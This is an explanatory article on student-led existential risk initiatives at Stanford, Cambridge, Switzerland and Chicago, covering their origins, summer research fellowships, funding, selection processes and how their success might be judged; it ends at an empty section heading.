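# Student-led existential risk initiatives at Stanford, Cambridge and other universities

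## What the initiatives are and how a summer fellowship works

Existential risk initiatives are university-linked programmes, run largely by students or recent graduates, that train people to work on threats to human survival. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) launched in May 2020, and similar programmes followed in Cambridge (CERI), Switzerland (CHERI) and Chicago. They have held reading groups, talks and conferences, but their best-known activity is the summer research fellowship, in which a student or junior researcher does eight to twelve weeks of paid research, usually under a mentor. Most of their known funding came from the foundation Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025). Most of the programmes later narrowed their focus to AI. From the start they aimed both to produce useful research and to draw able students into a small field. The main question about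 them is how far they achieved each aim.

### The risks in question

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or permanent collapse of civilisation. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity could recover. Every existential risk is therefore also a global catastrophic risk, but a war or pandemic could be a global catastrophe after which survivors rebuild.

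The usual academic reference is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), which sorts risks by scope (how many people and generations they affect) and severity (how badly). Existential risks are those that would cause death or permanent ruin across all or nearly all future generations. The category is somewhat wider than extinction and collapse, since it also includes a civilisation that survives but stagnates for good. To show why permanence matters so much, Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by another philosopher, Derek Parfit, that compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, Parfit saw a larger gap between the second and third than between the first and second, because only the third ends human history.

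Bostrom then estimates the size of the loss. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10<sup>16</sup> human lives lie ahead. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth, in expectation, a hundred million lives. This calculation assumes that possible future lives count as fully as present ones, which not every moral theory accepts. But it helps explain why someone might think money well spent on a ten-week student project that they hope will lower the risk of extinction by a tiny amount.

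People use "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" loosely. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) treats them as synonyms in its call for summer 2026. The US Congress, in definitions now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, limited "existential risk" to human extinction and applied "global catastrophic risk" to anything that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. COVID-19 could plausibly meet Congress's definition of a global catastrophic risk, but the Stanford course on human extinction from which SERI grew did not count it as one, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020). Stephen Luby, the infectious-disease specialist who taught the course with the historian of technology Paul Edwards, had in mind disasters "with no hope of recovery".

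That course covered nuclear war, pandemics (natural or engineered), uncontrolled AI and climate change. These four threats became the standard categories. In 2022 the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative sorted its projects into AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear risk and extreme climate change, with a further stream for projects that did not fit. The word "extreme" excludes most climate research, since the programmes wanted work on warming bad enough to threaten civilisation.

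### Effective altruism and its student groups

Many of the organisers came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good and act on them. Its introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, describes it as both a research field and a practical movement, and bases the case for it on the claim that some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources. Student groups are one of the main ways people join. A typical group runs an "introductory fellowship", an unpaid discussion course that lasts eight weeks, with an hour or two of preparation and a meeting of four to eight people each week. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Organizer Support Program (OSP)*, which trains the people who run such groups, tells them that they can "channel" their peers toward high-impact careers. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who was president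 of Stanford's group when SERI began, told The Stanford Daily that many effective altruists are interested in extinction because they want the long-run future to go well, and a catastrophe that ends or permanently ruins that future would be the worst outcome.

### From application to final talk

For the first SERI fellowship, in 2020, Stanford undergraduates had to find their own mentor and write a project proposal before they applied. The founder of the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI), Nandini Shiralkar, announced a 2022 programme that selected applicants through essay questions and then one short interview. Staff helped the 20 to 30 fellows develop a project and paired them with a mentor only after accepting them. Unlike SERI's mentor requirement, which favours students who already know a professor interested in the subject, CERI's order lets in students who have only read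 about it.

Some initiatives had a fairly light selection process. In 2023, the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative asked applicants to spend 60 to 90 minutes on short tasks and then do a 20-minute interview. ERA, which took over CERI's fellowship, has since developed a longer process. Applicants for its winter 2027 fellowship spent about two hours on essay questions. According to ERA's *About the Fellowship*, roughly the top fifth then had a first interview, and the most promising of those had a second, with references.

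Applicants then choose a research question, which is probably the hardest part for a beginner. SERI's advice on this was unusually blunt. A proposal had to be under 500 words and contain a research question, a method, an argument that the work would help reduce the risk of a global or existential catastrophe, and the applicant's main doubts. SERI considered a project on what climate models imply about the worst outcomes of solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) to be in scope, but not one on climate change and health in California. It judged that ten weeks was enough time to build toy models of how states bargain in a crisis, but not to work out which government policies would best reduce the risk of pandemics. Applicants also had to think about who would use the findings and how the research would reach them.

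The resulting questions varied a good deal. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Summer 2021 Undergraduate Research Fellowship* featured projects including a model of a bird flu outbreak that spreads between humans, a study of balanced diets for a world with abruptly reduced sunlight, and a study of nationalism, media and public opinion on nuclear risk in India. Another, on "novel ecosystems" and how to manage them, has a title that could belong to an ordinary ecology project.

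During the fellowship, a mentor advises each fellow weekly. At ERA, the mentor is an outside specialist who comments on the research in an hour-long call and suggests reading, collaborators and sometimes jobs. A research manager on ERA's staff keeps the project moving. ERA matches fellows with mentors but does not promise anyone a particular one, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) also used outside mentors, and its 2022 recruitment form offered them £40 an hour. A mentor who gave one hour a week would have earned £400 over the summer, compared with the fellow's stipend of £5,600.

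Fellows spend the rest of the week working on their own or with the cohort. They share an office, hear speakers, attend workshops and eat together. ERA counted more than 30 speakers and 15 workshops in its eight-week 2025 programme. *Applications Open UChicago XLab Summer Research Fellowship*, a 2024 advertisement from the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, quotes several fellows who said more about the other fellows than about their mentors. Organisers picked those comments, so they are weak evidence of how good the programme was and better evidence of what the organisers thought would attract applicants.

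The fellowships have paid enough to replace the income from an ordinary summer job. SERI offered $7,500 in 2020 and $8,000 for ten weeks in 2026. CERI paid £5,600 in 2022 and also covered accommodation in a Cambridge college, food and travel. ERA will pay its winter 2027 fellows £10,000 for ten weeks, but they must find and pay for their own housing.

At the end of the summer, SERI fellows produce a poster and give a presentation. ERA fellows speak at a research symposium and submit a policy brief, working paper, technical report or documented code. Chicago fellows produce anything from a literature review to a full paper, depending on their experience. A journal article is not the standard result in any of the three programs.

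### How this differs from a research centre

Cambridge already had a research centre on the same subject when CERI began. Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. CSER belongs to the university, employs postdoctoral researchers and has its own research areas, which continue from year to year.

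The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) also took students for the summer. *Summer Research Internship* describes four paid places in 2019 at £502.26 a week, not far below the £560 a week that CERI paid three years later. Each intern was to work with a CSER postdoctoral researcher on a specific project within the centre's research areas, typically leading to an academic paper. Applicants sent a one-page research proposal, a referee's name and, if they had one, an academic transcript. Interns therefore joined research that would have gone ahead without them, and their supervisors had a professional stake in the results. CERI, by contrast, hoped to take five to seven times as many people, let them work on almost any relevant topic, and had to find supervisors elsewhere.

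A fellowship of this kind depends on research centres for its mentors, and sometimes it takes the place of a centre's own fellowship. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, did not open its summer fellowship in 2021, and its staff instead helped run the one at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), according to SERI's announcement, *Summer Research Internship Stanford Existential Risks*. SERI had little permanent research staff. Founders Pledge's donor profile, *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, listed among SERI's needs about $100,000 a year for one postdoctoral fellow and the same amount toward the salary of Edwards, one of its two directors, who had no tenured post at Stanford.

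The two have since become a little less distinct at Cambridge. ERA's research managers are active researchers, and ERA now offers its best fellows funded full-time positions of six months or more.

### How far "student-led" is accurate

SERI, at Stanford, was only partly student-led. It belonged to the university's Center for International Security and Cooperation, and the professors who directed it, Luby and Edwards, gave it its standing in the university. Students did much of the organising. Jeyapragasan's title was "student collaborator", though the job included helping to design the summer programme and leading some of the work on it. In the Laidlaw Scholars Network's *Enabling Research in X-Risk*, a student from Trinity College Dublin describes a summer in Berkeley as assistant organiser of a SERI fellowship with about 30 fellows. The student arranged the office set-up and move-in with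 WeWork, helped design and furnish the floor, handled part of the budget, ran online events for remote fellows in the US and Europe, and planned a three-day retreat to bring them together with the other fellows.

CERI comes closer to being student-led in the plain sense. The *Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative* entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, calls it a network of academics and students, but students and recent graduates did most of the work of running it, as they did at CHERI. By 2023 the fellowship was no longer tied to a university and had become a project of the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA). ERA's *Announcing the ERA Cambridge Summer Research Fellowship* named the research charity Rethink Priorities as its fiscal sponsor, the body that holds a project's money and is legally responsible for it. ERA now has a professional staff and welcomes mid-career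 applicants, so "student-led" describes its origins better than its current form.

Chicago had both a student-led and a professor-led initiative. The student effective altruism group's website listed a summer fellowship called the Chicago School of Existential Risk. The physicist Daniel Holz, a professor, heads the university's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), and the University of Chicago Graham School's *Daniel Holz* identifies him as the lab's founding director.

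### Two aims, and what would count as success

CERI stated its aims more openly than most. It said a very successful project would slightly reduce the chance of extinction or permanent collapse, and "a secondary goal" was for fellows to learn about the field, gain skills and test their fit for it. That ranking puts research first, but in the same announcement Shiralkar said the programme's purpose was to create more opportunities for aspiring researchers, and so more people with the motivation, skills and relationships to work on these risks. On that account, the research serves mainly to train the fellows. The selection criteria reflect both aims, since CERI judged candidates on their ability to contribute and on their motivation to reduce existential risk, whereas a laboratory hiring a summer assistant would care mostly about ability.

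The Future of Life Institute's *The University of Chicago* (2023) summarizes a $380,000 grant for XLab and describes a goal closer to the second aim. It says XLab is focused "at this stage" on building student and faculty interest and hopes to have active research groups later.

If research is the aim, a fellowship can be judged by how many projects ended in a finished paper or report, whether other researchers cited them, and whether anyone used them to make a decision. The last is SERI's own standard, since it told applicants that a project had to be helpful, not just relevant. A harder test is whether the mentor, or the same student in an ordinary thesis, would have produced the work anyway.

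Where former fellows work some years later is easy to find out, but it can overstate how well a programme recruits people to the field. A programme that selects people for their motivation to work on existential risk will find many of them working on it afterwards, even if the summer changed nobody's plans. The relevant measure is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would probably be the best available way to estimate it. Founders Pledge recommended SERI to donors but conceded that its effects would be slow and diffuse, and that it might be only one of many influences on a student's career.

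The aim of "testing fit" makes outcomes even harder to count. A student who spends ten weeks on biosecurity, finds the work unsuitable and goes to medical school has learned what the fellowship was supposed to teach, but would be listed as a failure in a table of career outcomes. A project can also meet one of the two aims without meeting the other. A competent literature review by a second-year undergraduate may add almost nothing to the field but still determine what the student does for the next ten years.

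## Stanford, 2018 to 2021: from a first-year class to a funded initiative

Stephen Luby had the idea for the class that SERI grew out of. He grew up in Omaha, Nebraska, by an air command base that he considered an easy target for Soviet missiles, and he kept thinking about human extinction as he became an epidemiologist. According to The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020), he wrote to Paul Edwards, whom he had never met, in the summer of 2017 to propose that they teach a course on preventing extinction. Stanford had just hired Edwards, who was still in Michigan. He accepted within half an hour.

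Edwards told The Stanford Daily that he had spent 30 years on climate change and, before that, had mainly studied the role of computers in nuclear war. Between them, the two teachers knew pandemics, climate and nuclear weapons well. Neither was an AI researcher, though according to a 2023 article in the Anchorage Daily News, Edwards's first book was about the military origins of AI.

They developed the class in 2018 and first taught it in spring 2019 as THINK 65, "Preventing Human Extinction". They expected 40 students and got almost 100, according to Stanford News' *Stanford course on human extinction and cognitive biases strikes a chord* (2020), and about 100 enrolled the next year. These numbers slightly overstate interest in the subject, because THINK 65 belonged to Thinking Matters, a set of courses that satisfied a first-year requirement, and also counted toward two other requirements.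 Many of the students would have had to take a similar course anyway, though they chose this one over the others on offer.

Luby wanted the class because Stanford trains future leaders, who he thought should take these risks seriously. He also believed universities were the best place to work on the problem. He told the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability that governments think in the short term, non-governmental organisations have few resources and companies have no incentive to protect humanity, while a university has experts in many fields and plenty of young people with new ideas.

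### What the class taught

The class lasted ten weeks, with two 50-minute lectures and two discussion sections a week. *Preventing Human Extinction* (Edwards and Luby, 2020), the syllabus for the second year, lists nineteen lectures. Only eight dealt with a particular threat, with two each on pandemics, nuclear war, environmental destruction and AI. The other eleven covered topics such as why people find extinction hard to think about, how to forecast events that have never happened, and what people can do about problems with no permanent solution.

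Students read a timeline of accidental close calls with nuclear war and studied deterrence through the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by betraying the other, even though both would be better off if both cooperated than if both betrayed. They also covered nuclear winter, the cooling that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. The environmental lectures covered ocean acidification, phosphorus and fresh water as well as climate change.

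The syllabus for the AI lectures covered both people doing harm with AI and misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues aims its designers did not intend. Stanford News described the threat as "malevolent uses" of AI, while The Stanford Daily wrote of misalignment. Luby's first AI lecture came with readings on autonomous weapons and China's ambitions, and the second was about artificial superintelligence and how little chance people might have to learn from their mistakes with it. Edwards had expected students to worry most about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but some cared more about an AI that becomes as clever as people and destroys humanity, a risk that the Anchorage Daily News called "purely hypothetical". In 2023 he still ranked climate change above rogue AI, whereas Luby had rearranged the AI lessons to emphasize how near the danger might be.

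Much of the course was about psychology. Its two required books were *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark's book on AI. Luby lectured on three biases: optimism, a preference for the short term, and availability bias, the tendency to give more weight to whatever comes easily to mind. Nobody can remember a nuclear winter, so people tend to neglect the possibility. Luby and Edwards assigned fiction as a partial remedy, including David Mitchell's story "The Siphoners", since a story can make an unfamiliar disaster easier to imagine. But a vivid story may also make its disaster seem more likely than it is.

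The teachers had a rule never to discuss a problem without discussing solutions. They warned students against hoping for a "silver bullet", which Luby associated with films about lone heroes, and taught them to look for "silver buckshot", many partial measures that work together. Written work made up 60% of the grade and consisted of one project in stages: an annotated bibliography, an essay on a threat and the obstacles to averting it, an outline, and a final paper. One student wrote about a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and another about extinction through misaligned AI. Like the work SERI fellows would later do full-time, the project required a narrow question and several rounds of feedback.

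It was the eighth week before students discussed whether to prevent extinction at all. Effective altruists usually start with that question and the value of the long-run future. The rest of the reading list also drew more on climate policy and the history of technology than on effective altruism. It did not include *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book on existential risk, which Stanford's effective altruists were reading together online that spring.

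### Why COVID-19 did not count

The second year's class began over Zoom on 6 April 2020, when most students had left campus. Luby and Edwards added more discussion of pandemics, although COVID-19 was not, by their test, a catastrophe beyond recovery. Luby told The Stanford Daily that in the worst cases short of extinction, people would lose all their science and art, and most could no longer read.

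The class compared COVID-19 with the bubonic plague, which emptied entire cities, and with the epidemics that Europeans carried to the Americas. Humanity survived both, so even the American epidemics, which ravaged whole civilisations, would not count as an existential catastrophe.

Both teachers thought that an engineered disease was more likely to threaten human survival than a natural one. Their students had read about a Canadian team that rebuilt an extinct relative of smallpox for $100,000, using DNA ordered by post. The price mattered more to the argument than the virus, because a cheap method is hard to keep from people who would misuse it.

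COVID-19 was still useful for teaching. One student told Stanford News that the class could spend less time proving that pandemics were a threat and more on policy. In spring 2020 people changed their behaviour more abruptly than any campaign could have asked, but by Edwards's figures this cut global carbon dioxide emissions by only 5 to 8%. He concluded that large cuts would have to come from changes to infrastructure, not individual restraint.

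### The student group and the funder

Luby and Edwards had an audience from the class but no programme for students who wanted to go further. Most of the students who built one came from Stanford's effective altruism group, which had depended on one active organiser until 2019.

Kuhan Jeyapragasan, the next president, had arrived at Stanford in 2015 intending to become a doctor. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation within effective altruism, Jeyapragasan recalled doubting that choice, searching online for the most impactful careers and finding the organisation's website. Jeyapragasan found the Stanford group's meetings stimulating but intimidating, and mostly stayed away for three years. That changed in 2019, when Jeyapragasan took the place of a member who could not go to a retreat for group organisers. From September, the Centre for Effective Altruism paid Jeyapragasan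 to organise the group for 20 hours a week, instead of working as a teaching assistant as planned.

Jeyapragasan was persuaded by a simple argument. A career lasts about 80,000 hours, and persuading someone else to switch to more important work takes far fewer, so an organiser who changes even a few careers could do more good than by working on the problem directly. Universities are the obvious place to try, since they are full of able people who have not yet decided what to do. The argument holds only if those people would not have taken up the work anyway and turn out to be good at it. Luby spoke of building "skills and capacities" in students who already took these risks seriously, whereas Jeyapragasan hoped to change what students did with their lives.

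How the parties met is slightly unclear. Luby recalled that after the first class someone from effective altruism, "maybe Kuhan", contacted him, as did Open Philanthropy. The Stanford Daily originally credited Jeyapragasan with connecting the professors to the funder, then corrected this. Open Philanthropy first provided support in December 2019, five months before SERI became public.

SERI launched on 15 May 2020, housed in the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), a security studies centre. *Stanford Existential Risks Conference*, CISAC's announcement of a later conference, gives 2019 as the founding year, probably because it counts from the first class or the first grant. Of SERI's two directors, Edwards already held a fellowship at CISAC and Luby was already a senior fellow at its parent institute. The other partners were Stanford Global Health, the university's programme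 in science, technology and society, and the effective altruism group. About 20 undergraduates were involved at the start, some from the class and some from the effective altruism group. One of them, Amy Dunphy, told The Stanford Daily that the point was to build a community of people who cared about these problems and liked spending time together.

The class also led to a new track, "Catastrophic Risks and Solutions", within the science, technology and society major. Edwards gave the track a wider scope than either the class or SERI, so that students could study a large Bay Area earthquake or a campaign of genocide.

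### The first two summers

SERI's first project was the summer programme, for which it planned to fund 10 to 20 Stanford undergraduates at $7,500 each. Because of the pandemic, the programme ran remotely, from 22 June to 28 August 2020. The Stanford Daily gave differing accounts of how students found mentors. In May it reported that students had to find a mentor before applying, and in June that the programme matched applicants with mentors who knew their field. Perhaps SERI helped those who had not found a mentor themselves.

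"Scores" of detailed applications impressed Jeyapragasan. Some were about nuclear policy or bioengineering, but climate change was the most common subject. The Stanford Daily reported that accepting every proposal would have cost millions of dollars. Even 100 students at $7,500 each would have cost only $750,000, so the estimate was either inaccurate or included much more than stipends. SERI invited students it could not fund to do part-time projects or attend its speaker series.

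Unsurprisingly, many students proposed climate projects. They had grown up with the subject, one of SERI's directors specialised in it, and Stanford had plenty of professors who could supervise the work. But most climate research has no bearing on extinction or permanent collapse, and SERI tried to deal with this in the advice it later wrote for applicants. Two of its five examples of weak proposals were about climate. One was to study how the social cost of carbon (the estimated damage from each extra tonne of emissions) could justify faster cuts, and SERI objected that it showed no clear path to reducing the risk. A stronger proposal would have been to design a way to screen DNA orders so that nobody could buy the parts of a dangerous virus. SERI also came to discourage broad surveys of problems that already had experts, and it told beginners to read the Wikipedia article on their topic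 and look through its references before proposing anything.

In 2021 SERI opened the programme to students worldwide, still online and for ten weeks. It took about 70 people, at least three times as many as it had planned for the first summer, and a separate grant from Open Philanthropy paid for stipends. With help from the Future of Humanity Institute's staff, SERI was running one of the largest programmes of its kind within about a year of its launch. Its organisers were mostly students and had been involved in the field for only a year or two.

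The mix of subjects may already have been shifting. Of the nine 2021 projects that the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative featured, at least three were about machine learning or AI policy, and none had climate change in its title. This is weak evidence of a shift, because the initiative picked those nine from about 70 projects and the applicants were no longer only Stanford undergraduates.

### Reading groups and the 2021 conference

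Reading groups were the main activity during term. Jeyapragasan, posting as kuhanj, described them in the December 2020 forum post *Stanford EA has Grown During the Pandemic; Your Group Can Too*. When the pandemic closed the campus, the organisers moved their programmes online and let anyone join. More than half of the spring group on *The Precipice* came from outside Stanford. Attendance fell over the weeks, and the group would not have had enough people to continue with Stanford students alone. An online social with Cambridge's effective altruists led to a biosecurity group with members from several universities, and another group introduced students to AI safety.

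Jeyapragasan's post attributes the groups on *The Precipice* and AI safety to the effective altruism group. A few months later, Founders Pledge listed groups on the same subjects among SERI's activities. The same students ran both organisations, so the distinction probably meant little to them. It matters more for assessing what SERI achieved, because a student who joined the field after taking part in one of these groups could be counted as a success for either organisation.

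The Stanford Existential Risks Conference, on 17 and 18 April 2021, was the largest event of this period. It was free and held online, and more than 1,000 people from over 50 countries attended. The speakers included Ord, the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Paul Christiano, and Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO who had negotiated the New START nuclear treaty with Russia. Students did most of the organising, as they had for the summer programme.

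Students at the conference could hear from people who funded the field and advised those hoping to join it, as well as from researchers. The forum post *What Questions Should We Ask Speakers at the Stanford Existential Risks Conference?* lists twelve people for interviews and panels, including an analyst from Open Philanthropy, the head of another grant-making organisation, a careers adviser from 80,000 Hours and Jaan Tallinn, who had helped to found Cambridge's research centre. The conference also set aside time for one-to-one meetings. Luby sat on a panel about how to teach longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The other panellists, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt and the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Shelly Kagan, had also taught related courses.

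Jeyapragasan later had some regrets about this pace, at least for the effective altruism group. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Jeyapragasan described trying to turn the group into a "factory of impact", with big programmes and as much outreach as possible, somewhat to the detriment of the members who were already most committed. Jeyapragasan had come to believe that most of the good comes from a few people who think hard about the problems, which would make attendance a poor measure of success.

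### The case for donating to SERI

Soon after the conference, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommended SERI to donors. It argued that existential risks are among the most important problems a philanthropist can work on and that few organisations work on them. SERI was also young enough for one gift to greatly affect its development.

Founders Pledge gave considerable weight to prestige. It expected the Stanford and CISAC names to give SERI credibility and attract important people, and it cited the conference's list of participants as evidence. It also noted that Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, had begun her career with a CISAC fellowship. Her example reflects well on CISAC but is weak evidence for the value of a summer programme for undergraduates. Founders Pledge also hoped that a well-known postdoctoral fellowship would make applied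 work on these risks more respectable. Greaves had warned that academic philosophers tend to regard such work as undemanding, so doctoral students often put it off until later in their careers.

Founders Pledge's main argument was that SERI could create a "talent pipeline" by persuading students to spend all or part of their careers on these risks, and that some of them might become leading scholars or policymakers. It called this "plausible", a claim about as strong as the evidence allowed, and named no student whose plans SERI had changed. It admitted that the effects would be slow and hard to measure, and told donors that SERI, which had no long track record, might be a riskier choice than an established institute.

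The recommendation was not fully independent of Open Philanthropy, SERI's existing funder. Founders Pledge relied on Open Philanthropy's background research and disclosed that it had also received unrelated grants from Open Philanthropy. A donor who treated the two endorsements as separate opinions would have counted much of the same research twice.

The case for funding SERI rested mostly on students, but the money would have gone toward Edwards's salary and a postdoctoral researcher, who would study existential risk and teach one or two undergraduate courses a year. This is defensible, because students need teachers and a programme whose organisers keep graduating needs someone who stays. Founders Pledge also thought that SERI's success could prompt other leading universities to start their own initiatives, since university administrators watch what their most prestigious rivals do.

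## The model spreads to Cambridge, Switzerland and Chicago, 2021 to 2022

Two more initiatives appeared in spring 2021. Founders Pledge had hoped that university administrators would copy SERI, but a student started the one in Cambridge, and an organiser from a local effective altruism group started the one in Switzerland. Chicago followed in 2022, with a professor more closely involved.

### Switzerland

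Naomi Nederlof of EA Geneva proposed a six-week summer programme on global catastrophic risks for students at Swiss universities. The programme became the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI). The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from effective altruists, provided the first $34,064, for up to ten students. Ozzie Gooen, who assessed the proposal, explained the reasons for the grant in the fund's report on that round, *May 2021* (2021).

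Gooen trusted EA Geneva to run a small event but had two doubts. Planning was at an early stage, with some advisers still to find, and the best Swiss students might go elsewhere because SERI and others took applicants from anywhere in the world. In the programme's favour, that year Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was not running its own summer fellowship, which Gooen had thought was good but too small. Gooen did not expect much from the research itself, because summer projects of this kind often seemed not "directly useful", though they could hint at better work to come.

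The feared shortage of students did not occur. CHERI first invited students at Swiss universities and Swiss students abroad, then seems to have opened to the rest of Europe as demand grew. Other programmes that were full also referred four students, whom CHERI said it could take but might not be able to pay. *July 2021*, the fund's next report, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, describes a further $11,094 grant to cover these four. Asya Bergal, who assessed the grant, was unsure how good the new programme was, but thought some students would benefit just from having some structure for their research. Bergal also thought it would be unhealthy to have paid and unpaid students in the same cohort.

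CHERI, a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland, served the whole country, whereas SERI had begun with undergraduates at one university. The EA Forum's entry *Swiss Existential Risk Initiative* describes its aim as involving professors and researchers, as well as students, in work on global catastrophic risks. By 2022 its summer fellowship had grown to 21 fellows and eight weeks. The fellows worked remotely except during the first week and the last weekend, when they met in person, because CHERI wanted to test whether a short time together gives most of the benefit of a whole summer together.

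### Cambridge

Nandini Shiralkar came to Trinity College to study engineering during the pandemic and spent lockdown planning projects. According to Trinity College Cambridge (2022), she founded CERI in April 2021 and by July was welcoming ten students from seven countries to its first summer fellowship. CSER, the university's research centre on existential risk, supported CERI. Its executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, called the first summer "a great success" and praised the fellows and their projects. He spoke as a supporter, in an article about an award Shiralkar had won, so this is not an independent assessment of the research.

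CERI's second summer programme, in 2022, was the most residential of the three. Its 24 fellows lived at Emmanuel College, worked in one office in central Cambridge and could do a project as a group. CERI had hundreds of applicants, yet more than 60% of the fellows it chose were undergraduates rather than doctoral students, according to ERA's launch announcement.

By then CERI had become a parent body for several projects. Students ran its introductory course on their own and ran the fellowship with full-time "community builders". In 2022 CERI had room for about one in 27 applicants. Shiralkar told Trinity that in an ideal world every talented undergraduate who wanted to work on existential risks would have the support to do so, and that CERI existed to make that happen.

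### Chicago

The Chicago initiative, like Stanford's, followed a class. In spring 2021 the physicist Daniel Holz and the sociologist James Evans taught "Are We Doomed? Confronting the End of the World" over Zoom. Their syllabus (Holz and Evans, 2021) began with nuclear war and the Doomsday Clock. For the final project, students made "one modest object" that would belong to a future world, such as a recipe for clean water. University of Chicago Magazine described the class as a proving ground for a laboratory Holz was planning, which would teach students about these risks whatever careers they went into. Holz found it hard to inform people "without leaving them despondent", a problem that Luby and Edwards had tried to solve at Stanford by always teaching solutions alongside threats.

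The summer fellowship began in 2022 as the Chicago School of Existential Risk. Open Philanthropy supported it with $207,000 over 18 months. The university's student effective altruism group advertised it as a twelve-week, in-person programme on AI and biosecurity, leaving out nuclear war and climate change. A later Open Philanthropy grant page gives the Chicago School as the former name of the Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), so the fellowship the students advertised and the professor's laboratory ended up as one programme. Holz told Physics Today that more than 100 students had taken part since 2022 (*Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*, 2026).

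Chicago differed from the other programs mainly in recruitment. In its first summer it advertised only to the university's own students, and about two-thirds of the fellows were new to both effective altruism and existential risk. The next year it became more like the others. XLab's *Applications open! UChicago Existential Risk Laboratory's 2023 Summer Research Fellowship* (2023) announced a fellowship of ten weeks instead of twelve, added nuclear and climate projects, and opened applications to students from elsewhere who could legally work in the United States. The program still welcomed people with no background in the subject and asked applicants to spend no more than 90 minutes on the form.

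### Who got in, summer 2022

SERI, CHERI and CERI ran at the same time in summer 2022, and their organisers gave comparable figures.

| | SERI | CHERI | CERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 weeks | 8 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Format | 12 fellows in person, 21 remote | Mostly remote, with a week and a weekend in person | In person |
| Applicants | About 325 | About 80 | About 650 |
| Places | 33 | 21 | 24 |
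| Acceptance rate | About 10% | About 26% | About 4% |
| Stipend | $7,500 | CHF 6,000 (about $6,000) | £5,600 (about $7,060) |
| Other costs covered | Travel and housing for in-person fellows | Travel and housing for in-person events | Travel, housing and food |
| Selection | Short written answers, then an interview | One-page project or five possible questions, then an interview and a reasoning exercise with a short essay | About two hours of essay questions, marked blind by two people, then an interview |

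SERI and CHERI both paid stipends of about $750 a week. CERI paid slightly over $700 but also gave its fellows free housing and meals, which may be one reason it attracted twice as many applicants as SERI. CERI also spent about £500 on Facebook and LinkedIn advertising, in addition to the effective altruism forums and chat groups that all three could use.

The three groups of applicants were probably not equally strong. If they had been, someone better than 85% of them would have won a place at CHERI, narrowly missed one at SERI and fallen well short of one at CERI. The same person could also apply to all three, and CERI referred applicants to other programmes in its announcement, so someone it turned down might have spent the summer doing much the same thing elsewhere. The rates are fellows divided by applications, so if some people declined an offer, each programme was a little less selective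 than its rate suggests.

A 4% rate shows that CERI could be very selective. It judged applicants partly on their motivation to reduce existential risk, and two hours of essays on the subject are much easier for someone who has already read about it. Blind marking stops markers from favouring friends, but it doesn't offset that advantage. CERI's organisers thought afterwards that they might have selected for earlier involvement in the field more than Chicago had. They must also have turned away dozens of applicants who were about as good as the ones they took, and small differences between markers probably decided some of the places.

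CHERI had less choice, with fewer than four applicants for each place, but it also chose some fellows because they knew little about existential risk or effective altruism. Most of these newcomers had heard of CHERI through Swiss university newsletters. Nederlof considered them high-risk, high-reward. An applicant who was already committed would probably have found a similar place elsewhere, so admitting a newcomer could make more difference.

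That argument is about counterfactual impact, and it seems right about recruitment. But newcomers need part of an eight-week summer to learn what others have written, so their research will probably be weaker, and some will lose interest. CERI's approach makes more sense if the aim is good research by September. An initiative that aims for both recruitment and good research will have to give up some of each, and CHERI's mixed cohort was perhaps a reasonable compromise.

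SERI's selection process had changed the most since its first summer. In 2020 SERI required applicants to submit a proposal, but in 2022 it asked only for short written answers. The staff member responsible for each subject then helped fellows find a mentor and a project, which made it easier for students to apply without a project idea.

Some people objected to the length of CERI's application form. In a discussion below ERA's announcement, one commenter suggested a shorter first round, since hundreds of people had spent hours on an application and received no feedback. The commenter knew people who had spent more than five hours on applications to these fellowships. At CERI's estimate of two hours each, the unsuccessful applicants spent about 1,250 hours in total, or more than 50 hours for every fellow admitted. A successful applicant replied that writing a proposal had been worth the time,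 because it meant reading research agendas and checking that the idea filled a gap, but admitted to possible bias. Shiralkar said CERI had deliberately made the form long to help applicants explore the field, and that several had said they learned something from it.

Both sides have a point, but about different applicants. Those who nearly got in, or who were about to choose a research topic anyway, may well have gained from the exercise. It is harder to see what applicants with little chance gained from two hours of essays and no feedback. A short first round would have spared many of them the rest of the application, but they would have lost whatever they learned from it.

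### Reading courses run from Cambridge

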